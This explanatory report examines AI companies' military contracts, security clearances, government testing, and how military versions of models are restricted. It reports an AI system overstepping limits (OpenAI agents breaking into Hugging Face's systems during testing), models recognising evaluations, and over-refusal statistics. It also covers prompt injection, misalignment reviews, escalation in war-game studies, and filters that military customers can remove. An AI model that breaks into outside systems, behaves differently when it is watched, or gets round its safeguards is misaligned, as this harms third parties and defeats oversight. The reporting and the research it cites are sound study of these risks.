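Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to this arrangement. She told The Intercept that companies whose models had recently broken into other firms' networks during testing may not be fit to help build guardrails. She thinks the forecasts these companies have published so far offer little evidence and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or "existential" danger. She regards a company's reports on the risks of its own products as a conflict of interest, and wants independent assessors to make the judgements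 that lives depend on.

The conflict of interest is a good reason not to let OpenAI's forecasts settle whether the Pentagon should buy from the company, but a weaker reason not to ask OpenAI at all. Developers see what an unreleased model can do months before anybody else, and the Pentagon would be foolish not to want to know. Khlaaf's own example also weakens part of her argument, because models breaking into outside systems during a test are a small case of AI getting out of its makers' control, which is the kind of risk she says the companies exaggerate. The Pentagon should hear the companies' forecasts and pay somebody independent to check them.

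Together, these duties let company staff learn about military work and comment on it, but give them no control over it. Later versions of the contracts add deliverables that the government has redacted.

### How a clearance binds a researcher

A security clearance lets a researcher see classified information but restricts what they can say about it. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager*, another job advertisement, covers two especially restricted kinds of work. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that the government divides into separately controlled compartments, and special access programmes each keep their own list of approved people. Staff go through an "indoctrination" when they join such a programme and a debriefing when they leave. The government has to approve each person's access, and OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team dedicated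 to managing the paperwork.

A top-secret clearance does not give a researcher access to everything at that level, because she must also need the information for her work. If she sees the model do something strange in one programme, she may therefore be unable to tell the colleague who trained it, even if that colleague also has a clearance. Sometimes she can describe the problem without revealing secrets, for example by saying that the model invents sources when it summarises long reports. But if the fault appears only with one agency's target lists, she may have to describe the lists to give a useful account of it.

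The same problem arises further up the company. American security rules let a contractor formally exclude uncleared directors from classified information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, may therefore include people who cannot lawfully hear the evidence about a classified one. Paul Nakasone, the retired head of the National Security Agency, is the member most likely to be allowed to hear it. The others might have to rely on a summary that someone else has judged safe to give them.

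A researcher who believes that something illegal is happening can report it through official channels. At least under ordinary defence contracts, Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects contractors' employees from reprisal for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, including breaches of law related to the contract, abuse of authority and serious dangers to public safety. They can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, or a company official who investigates misconduct. The law does not allow them to pass classified material to someone without the necessary clearance, so in practice the Pentagon's inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress are the safest choices.

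These channels are for reporting wrongdoing, which seriously limits their use under an "all lawful purposes" clause. Suppose a researcher learns that analysts are using the model to sort through location data that the government bought legally. She may think this crosses her company's red line, and the company may agree. But an inspector general who finds no breach of law, contract or authority has no grounds to pursue her complaint. Only her employer can then act on it, and only if the contract gives it the right to.

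Clearances also give the customer some influence over who is in the loop. The government grants them and can withdraw them, so a researcher who makes herself unpopular with the Pentagon could lose her access without any decision by OpenAI. There is no public evidence that this has happened. American clearances also normally go only to citizens, and many of the people who know most about how language models fail are not American, so the researchers best placed to recognise a problem may never get access.

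### Barak's case for evaluations and mitigations

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, reluctantly defended the Pentagon agreement in a March 2026 personal essay, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He would have preferred that AI companies work on science, health care and education before weapons or spying, and that another company do the military work.

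Barak worries mainly about democracy. Authoritarian governments have always needed a large and obedient bureaucracy, and AI agents could supply one that never leaks, blows the whistle or refuses an illegal order. He imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each agent might be perfectly aligned and still audit someone chosen for political reasons, because it has only the information in its task. A human auditor goes home, reads the news and may work out what is going on. If he is right, even complete success at aligning individual models would not prevent this kind of abuse.

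Barak proposes treating mass surveillance and similar abuses the way AI companies already treat biological and cyber risks. Researchers would build evaluations of how well a model can collect, analyse and de-anonymise people's data on a large scale. The company would then add mitigations, measure how well they work, and track the risk from one model to the next. Some results would have to stay secret, but the process could be public. He thinks these safeguards and a shared understanding with the Pentagon matter much more than the wording of the contract. He also wants OpenAI to begin with the least risky and most familiar uses, and was glad that the agreement left out intelligence agencies such as the NSA.

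He distinguishes between using AI to fire weapons and using it to choose targets. He argues that a large model in a data centre is a poor way to steer a drone because the enemy can jam the radio link. Helping people select targets is a real possibility, though, and he calls it a very heavy burden. He says OpenAI should not expand into it "without very extensive testing of safety and reliability".

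The comparison with biology and cyber works better for targeting than for surveillance. Testers can give a model a thousand old cases in which the truth about a building is now known and count how often it gets the building wrong, though this doesn't settle what error rate is acceptable. With surveillance, the model may do exactly what the analyst asked. Matching names across two databases could be a payroll check or the start of a list of protesters, and the request might look the same in both cases. Readers who replied to the essay made a similar objection. Barak agreed that surveillance would need different methods but thought the general approach carried over. He added that an abuser would have to get past the safeguards on a huge scale without being noticed, which is harder than doing it once. That helps only if someone can notice the abuse, and OpenAI may not be able to on a classified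 network.

OpenAI has not visibly taken up his proposal. Neither its *Preparedness Framework* nor the governance framework it wrote two months after the essay tracks mass surveillance. Barak said he was confident that researchers could build the evaluations given enough time, but less confident that they would have that time.

Someone replying to Barak asked whether he had read the full contract and, if not, how he could be so sure of what it allowed. He answered other criticisms but doesn't appear to have answered that question in public. The question damages his case less than it would damage one that rested on the contract's wording, but it still matters because OpenAI's right to run its safeguards comes from the contract, and a later clause can weaken an earlier one. An alignment researcher who has seen only the published excerpts can't know how much of her work the Pentagon is obliged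 to accept.

### Letters, a court brief and resignations

Employees who disliked the agreements had other ways to object. When Anthropic went to court in March over its designation as a supply-chain risk, the nonprofit Protect Democracy organised an amicus brief, a filing in which outsiders to a case give the court their views. AI researchers at Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google signed it. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), they argued that Anthropic's concerns about the technology and policy were legitimate.

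Alex Turner, then an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, was one of the signatories, and his essay is the most detailed account of how a researcher tried to change a military deal from inside. He did not think Google would care if a hundred engineers like him resigned, but he thought it would care very much about losing one or two people it could not replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and got him to sign the brief. Dean's was the most prominent of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind.

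Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. They remembered that the company had dropped Project Maven and worried that it might sign and later back out. This is good evidence that staff can make a customer nervous, but the brief did not make Google refuse.

Turner, a determined critic inside Google, also wrote a 25-page alternative, which he later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Under this plan, a seven-member body would review contracts that might involve targeting or the profiling of people who were not already under investigation. Four members would come from AI research, two from the division that sells to governments, and one from outside these groups. They would normally have ten working days to review a contract, and could find that it broke the company's standards but could not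 block it. If the chief executive overrode their finding, the override would appear in a yearly count visible to all the company's AI staff, which would make ignoring the body somewhat embarrassing.

Nobody at Google gave Turner an assessment of the plan. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to employees who reported to them, who liked the plan but said an answer would take months. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but says Google could then have declined the deal.

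In late April, Turner joined more than 600 colleagues in signing a letter that asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. He thought that refusing all of it was the wrong line to draw, but better than none. Google signed the agreement, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this," he posted, as quoted in Fortune (2026). He objected that Google had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" instead of firm limits. He then left without another job.

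Others left too, though few of them worked on alignment:

- Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI, resigned in early March, as Oreskovic (2026) reported. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". A clarification in The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026) points out that she was not a researcher.
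- René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of the Android platform at Google, announced in June that he was going. His decision had become "unavoidable", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.
- Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, resigned in October. She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well, and to the race to deploy AI agents in general, as Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, recounts.

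Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reported that the BBC spoke that month to several DeepMind staff who had resigned over military work or were about to. Dean left in August, but it isn't clear that military work was the reason. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that he was founding a start-up with three colleagues. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but admitted that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

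The April letter had less than a sixth as many names as the 2018 petition against Project Maven. Google also had more to fear from refusing this time, because the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business and Google's main competitors had already accepted similar terms.

### Does presence bring influence?

By Turner's account, Hassabis believes that people on the inside can make a difference. He once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Google refused. He has since come to distrust such boards because he thinks they "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis, and he prefers to take part in the decisions himself. People who stay can catch faults, argue against the worst ideas, and build safeguards that nobody else would build. If they all leave, the Pentagon will still have the model, and fewer people who understand it will be monitoring its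 use.

Turner answers that an insider with a say in decisions faces the same crisis as a board would, with worse incentives. Such a person owns shares in the company, has friends among their colleagues and bases part of their self-image on working there, and nobody outside can see what they argued for. Turner also questions what insiders' influence has achieved. As he reads it, Google's classified agreement contains no binding concession to the employees who objected, and if they could not win one on so clear an issue, he doubts that they ever will. Worse, in his view, customers and managers learn that people who sign pledges will stay whatever happens.

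This argument is persuasive about Google's contract but weaker as a general claim, because successful influence is often invisible to outsiders. Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, and hardly anyone outside the company knew for two months. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' tests. In both cases staff could object to something specific, either a product with an obvious purpose or a model with measured faults. They had neither under the classified agreements, because the Pentagon chooses the uses later and may never tell the company what they were.

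Turner himself gives one of the better reasons for having alignment researchers present. Google's plans for catching a deceptive model depend heavily on reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Turner expects that Gemini runs for the military in an isolated data centre that sends nothing back to Google. He says this is a guess, but it is plausible. If he is right, nobody there will read that reasoning unless the military trains people to do it. An alignment researcher with a security clearance would have valuable work to do there, and she would be judging the model's behaviour, which she is qualified to do, rather than the morality of a mission.

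It becomes a problem when a company uses her presence to reassure people about something else. OpenAI said it was confident that the Pentagon could not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and cited its personnel in the loop as "additional assurance". A researcher who improves classifiers can give very little such assurance unless she can also see how people use the model and make them stop. Her name and reputation still make the claim more credible. If she later concludes that the claim is false and resigns, she may be unable to explain why in public, so outsiders would learn less from her resignation than they did from Turner's.

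Having alignment researchers in the loop is therefore probably useful for catching technical faults but, so far, of little use as a check on what the customer does. OpenAI could make it more useful, or at least let outsiders judge how useful it is, by publishing how many security-cleared alignment researchers it has, whom they report to, and whether they can suspend a use while someone senior reviews it. It could almost certainly publish this without revealing military secrets.

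## Testing a model before the military uses it

Several groups may examine a frontier model before anyone in the military uses it. Its maker tests it for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. A government AI institute may test it for threats to national security. Security officials check the servers and networks it will run on, and the Pentagon should test how well it does military work. The order of these checks varies, and some happen at the same time.

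| Check | Who does it | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company evaluations | The AI company | The model stayed within the company's limits on its own tests | How it behaves on military work |
| National security tests | The Commerce Department's AI institute, the National Security Agency | What the model could do in a cyberattack, for example | Whether its answers are reliable |
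| Security authorisation | Assessors and government security officials | The system can hold sensitive data | Whether the model behaves well |
| Military testing and evaluation | The Pentagon and the armed services | The model does a particular job well enough | How it does any other job |

The clearest public statement that the last check takes place is in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in its court case against the Pentagon. The brief describes a "rigorous and multilayered testing, evaluation, and approval process by the government" that every model must go through before deployment. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the Pentagon was arguing that the company might interfere with military operations, and a government check on every model makes that harder to believe. But it would have been foolish to invent the process in a case against the people who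 run it, so something of the kind very probably exists. The brief doesn't describe the tests or the scores a model needs, and much of the process could be about security.

According to the brief, Anthropic can influence how its models behave for the Pentagon only before they go into operation. If testing misses a fault, the company may never hear about it.

### What security authorisation shows

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's standard security assessment for cloud services. An assessor checks the service against a long list of controls on matters such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data, and how quickly staff fix known flaws. "High" is the strictest grade, meant for systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic damage. The Pentagon's Impact Levels add military requirements. A government official then weighs the remaining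 risk and decides whether to let the system operate.

Claude has passed much of this testing. According to Anthropic's brief, it received FedRAMP High authorisation and permission to handle Pentagon work at Levels 4 and 5, which are both for unclassified data.

These authorisations show that a system can hold sensitive data, but not that the model behaves well. A model on a secure server can still invent a source, misread a date or recommend a reckless plan. In July 2025, shortly before the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI, the company's model Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Checking xAI's encryption would not have revealed the problem. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, attributed the episode to a change xAI had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions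 a model receives before a user's question.

Some security problems come from the model's behaviour rather than the server, and a list of controls written for ordinary cloud software is a poor way to find them. A model may obey instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document it is summarising, an attack known as prompt injection. Khlaaf also pointed out that if the military trains a model further on secret material, an outsider may be able to recover some of that material from the model's answers.

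### The Pentagon's own tests

When the Pentagon announced its four contracts with AI companies in July 2025, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether anyone had vetted the models first. An official replied that the department would assess risks as part of the prototype work and was "exercising risk management practices", but declined to say more.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, called the reply a missed opportunity. He thought the department should have said it would work with the companies on testing and evaluation. When he ran the centre, he kept sensitive details from reporters but felt he owed the public some account of its testing. He was happy for staff to experiment with the models, but before they used one in operations, he wanted the companies to share their internal results and the government to be able to run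 its own tests.

Shanahan also asked whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that contain everything a model has learned. Testers need the weights to study what happens inside the model, or to retrain it slightly and see whether an unwanted behaviour comes back. Without them, testers can only ask the model questions and read its answers. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. This is understandable, since anyone who steals them has the whole product, but it limits what an independent government tester can find out.

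Anthropic's other evidence was weaker than it sounded. A spokesperson cited an international certificate for responsible AI management, which concerns how a company organises its work rather than how often its model is wrong. The spokesperson also said that Claude was the model least likely to hallucinate, or make things up, and cited a leaderboard called MASK. But MASK was designed to test honesty, meaning whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. A model can be honest in this sense and still give the wrong location for a missile battery.

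Khlaaf objected mainly to the speed. She said that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon took with these four contracts, and that independent assessment has long been a basic requirement for military systems. She expected the models to fail the usual thresholds for critical military use.

This criticism is a little unfair if it is aimed only at the contracts, because they paid for prototypes, and a department can reasonably buy a prototype to test it. Khlaaf answers that experiments carry risks too, especially if they involve real military data. Her point became stronger as the models spread. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil only five months after it signed the contracts. It does not appear to have published any results showing how well Gemini, the portal's first model, did on military work in the meantime.

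The Pentagon also had fewer people who could ask for such results. Its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees trials of new equipment under realistic conditions and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it from 94 staff to about 45. Khlaaf said the cut "speaks for itself". It has less bearing on chatbots than she suggests, because the office concentrates on major weapons and large programmes and would probably not have tested an office assistant. But the office's independence from the officials who buy equipment is valuable, and with fewer staff it will have less time for a kind of product it has hardly dealt with.

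The Pentagon knows how to run a useful test of a language model. In January 2025 its AI office announced the results of a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three popular models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible faults and biases. The testers knew the work, and the tasks were ones they might give to a model. However, a count of faults isn't an error rate, and medical notes are very different from intelligence reports. A similar exercise with intelligence analysts would be much more informative than another security certificate.

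Autonomous weapons go through a separate procedure under a Pentagon directive that requires testing and senior review, but a model that drafts reports does not count as an autonomous weapon.

### The classified tests and the unpublished framework

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a plan that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). It chose a narrower plan, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directed several departments to develop classified tests of AI models' capabilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough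 to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section of the order to require a licence or approval.

The departments had 60 days to work out the details with the AI companies. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The next day, officials met companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

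Some of the framework's contents leaked. The reviews would not cover lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) adds that officials encouraged companies to hand over the covered models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then see a nearly finished model but have less time to test it before release. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

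AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that only the participating companies will know the details. Semafor's columnist compared the arrangement to secret methods of approving medicines, but thought it more likely that the government had not yet worked out much to hide. The secrecy is partly justified, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, and questions about breaking into computers could help attackers. Neither reason applies to the basic procedure, such as who reviews the results and what happens if a model does badly.

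Taking part in the new reviews is voluntary, but a company might hesitate to refuse. Earlier in the dispute over AI safety, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, because officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Gold's CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, recounts that episode and describes confusion inside the companies about which models the reviews would cover.

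The framework matters less for military deployments than its name suggests. Its tests measure how dangerous a model could be in a cyberattack, but not whether the model's summary of an intercepted phone call is right. The NSA, which decides which models the framework covers, is part of the Pentagon, so the same department buys the models and helps judge how dangerous they are.

Much of the government's expertise in testing AI is in a small Commerce Department centre. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White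 House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Gold's sources said the centre deleted the announcement a few days later because the White House thought it conflicted with the coming executive order. The White House also told the centre to stop talking to the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

Officials have since argued over whether the centre or the NSA should do the testing. The centre had about 30 staff, roughly a third as many as the British AI Security Institute. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. By November the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to a White House office, according to ABC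 News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that officials will now alter or hide inconvenient results. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

The loss of published results is a serious problem for anyone outside the government. A Pentagon official with the right clearance may still be able to read the centre's findings, but a congressional staffer, an ally or an alignment researcher at another company may not. British tests could fill some of the gap, but *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wants American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tests them. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October two senators,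 Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, asked the administration to make safety standards and independent testing compulsory.

A government tester can run some tests that no company can. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Gold the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A company can't test for that properly because it would have to know the secrets.

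### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers without access to classified work have mostly tested the models on invented crises. Their results are relevant to operational planning, which Anthropic lists among Claude's military uses. A model that helps draw up options can make a headquarters more likely to favour war, even if the model makes no decisions.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. In rare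 cases they used nuclear weapons. A raw version of GPT-4, without the later training that makes a model safer and more helpful, behaved worst, which suggests that this training has some effect on how a model handles a crisis.

That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and the setup of the game. When the researchers had a model write out a team's discussion, the team members agreed far too easily. Telling the model that every player was a pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. A planner who asks a model to play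 several disagreeing advisers may therefore get much the same opinion from all of them. The experts were also playing a game, and might have been more careful with real lives at stake.

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 short scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models also often recommended more forceful action when advising the United States and Britain than when advising China and Russia. This is worrying because a military that uses one model may come to treat its tendencies as neutral analysis. But the models in the test chose from a fixed set of answers, whereas a staff officer can ask for another option or tell the model that it has missed something.

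For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose what to announce and what to do, which could differ. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, but full-scale nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing badly.

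The headline figure is less alarming than it looks. Payne's game was about nuclear confrontation and gave players many escalation options. It had no human players for comparison, and no armed force is known to let a chatbot decide on a nuclear strike. Newer models have also surpassed all three that he tested. His finding about deadlines is more useful. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. Deadlines are common in real military crises, and a tester who left them out would have judged the model cautious.

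### Accuracy on military tasks

Much less public evidence exists on how often models get ordinary military work right. FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, took a small open model from OpenAI and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They also wrote tests on ground combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The small model matched or beat GPT-5 on nearly all of them. That is encouraging for edge deployment, which needs small models. But the company that built the model also wrote the tests, and matching GPT-5 does not show that either model is good enough to rely on.

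The US Air Force has run tests that are closer to real operations. In a series of experiments called DASH, software and human staff draw up battle plans for the same problem. After one experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the options from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human options, which usually took around 19 minutes to produce. If those figures are representative, refusing to use such software could also lead to deaths. But the 97% figure covers only the best system, and the software was built for this job, so the result is weak evidence of how well a general-purpose chatbot would do. The planners also worked on a prepared problem, whereas in a real battle some information would be missing and some would be false because the enemy had planted it.

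Even a low error rate can matter if enough people use the model. Khlaaf warned in DefenseScoop that small mistakes in administrative work can build up and reach intelligence and decisions. For example, a wrong figure in a summary could be copied into a briefing and then into a plan, by which time nobody remembers that a model supplied it. Testing one answer at a time won't catch this, so the Pentagon would have to follow a sample of answers through a headquarters and see which errors people corrected.

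### Operators who trust the model too much

Officials usually answer worries about accuracy by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. That helps only if the human notices when the model is wrong.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and Wagner (2024) asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission. The volunteers saw a quick series of images, judged one of them from memory, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, most volunteers changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. The volunteers had no military training and couldn't look at the image again. A trained analyst with other sources would probably do better, though one under time pressure may be in much the same position.

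In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew most. The respondents were members of the public answering a survey, so the study can't show how air defence crews would behave. But it suggests that a short introductory course for GenAI.mil's users could make over-trust worse.

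The best evidence from real operations about over-trust in automated systems predates language models. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a similar system. The Army had relied more on the automatic system, while the Navy trained its crews to stay in charge of theirs. Patriot's software followed fixed rules and failed more predictably than a language model does, but the comparison still suggests that over-trust depends heavily on training and habits, which an armed force can change.

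Testing the model alone is therefore not enough. A model that is wrong 5% of the time but whose users catch almost every mistake may be safer than one that is wrong 2% of the time and that everybody believes. The Pentagon could measure how well users catch mistakes by slipping known errors into an exercise and counting how many they miss.

### Faults that tests may miss

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in testing as in use. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might behave differently when tested.

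Anthropic's Risk Report argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, which lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring.

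This conclusion is reassuring, but it will not hold indefinitely. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, each improvement makes them less safe. A customer can also make them less safe by connecting them to more powerful tools, even if the models themselves do not improve. METR reviewed Anthropic's general case, not the Pentagon's use of Claude, so the Pentagon would need a separate assessment for any agent it connects to its own networks.

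In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* from the Office of Ted Lieu. Anthropic disclosed a similar breach, and in August Meta became the third large AI company to do so, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The testers learned something important about their models, but other companies bore the harm. The Pentagon would have to be at least as careful about where it tests an agent as about where it uses one, particularly if the test runs on a network connected to real operations.

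Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones in a set of 1,000. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Because the study asked the models directly, it does not show that they think about this unprompted. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's safety tests, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in a November 2026 review of the card.

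A model that recognises a test may take more care than usual, even if it isn't hiding anything, and its score then overstates how well it will do in ordinary use. Military tests are especially vulnerable to this because testers without access to real intelligence reports have to invent them, and invented reports tend to be tidier than real ones. The Pentagon could do better by adding old reports whose outcomes are known to the model's ordinary work, so that neither the model nor its operator can easily tell which reports are tests.

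## How military versions of a model are restricted, and who can change the restrictions

The model a soldier uses may behave differently from the one the public uses, even if both are called Claude or ChatGPT. The company that developed it may have trained the military version differently. The people who set it up may have given it other instructions, loosened the filters around it, or put it on servers the company cannot reach. Some of these changes take a long time, and only the company can make them. Others take minutes, and the company may never learn of them.

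### What stops a model from answering

Most refusals come from safety training. After the initial training, the company trains the model further on examples of how to behave, including requests it should turn down. This training changes the model's weights, so changing its effects means changing the model itself. For Claude, Gemini and the main ChatGPT models, normally only the company can do that. But anyone can download the weights of an open model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and retrain it, and OpenAI cannot undo the result.

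Instructions are much easier to change. The operator, meaning whoever sets up the software, can use a system prompt to tell the model that its users are intelligence analysts or that it must avoid a certain subject. On a military network, the operator may be Palantir or a Pentagon office rather than the AI company. A system prompt can make a model more willing to help, but it does not reliably override the model's training.

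Filters check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Many are classifiers, which can also flag suspicious use for someone to examine later. Whoever runs the servers can adjust a filter or switch it off without changing the model. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) counted blank answers separately from refusals because they thought that filters had probably caused the blanks and that a military customer could have those filters removed fairly easily.

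Who can change a military model's restrictions depends largely on which servers it runs on. If the AI company cannot access the network, it has to get everything right before delivery or persuade someone who has access to install corrections.

### Why a military wants fewer refusals

A public model has little evidence of who is using it. A question about how nerve agents affect the body could come from a poisoner or from a medic treating casualties, and a question about how a militia builds roadside bombs could come from a recruit or from the engineers who have to clear the road. If the model refuses to answer everyone, most of the public loses very little, but the medic and the engineers go without answers they badly need.

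Some requests are legitimate only in a military setting. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Hardly anyone would want it to comply, but ranking targets is routine work for a military headquarters in wartime.

FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, the company that trained the small military model described earlier, tried to measure the problem. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and used another language model to help sort the answers. Here are the results for some of the best-known models. A deflection is a vague reply or a change of subject, and the remaining answers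 were blank or admissions of ignorance.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered the most questions from American soldiers. Refusal rates also depended on a model's settings. One version of Grok refused 42% of the questions when it answered immediately and 83% when it reasoned first.

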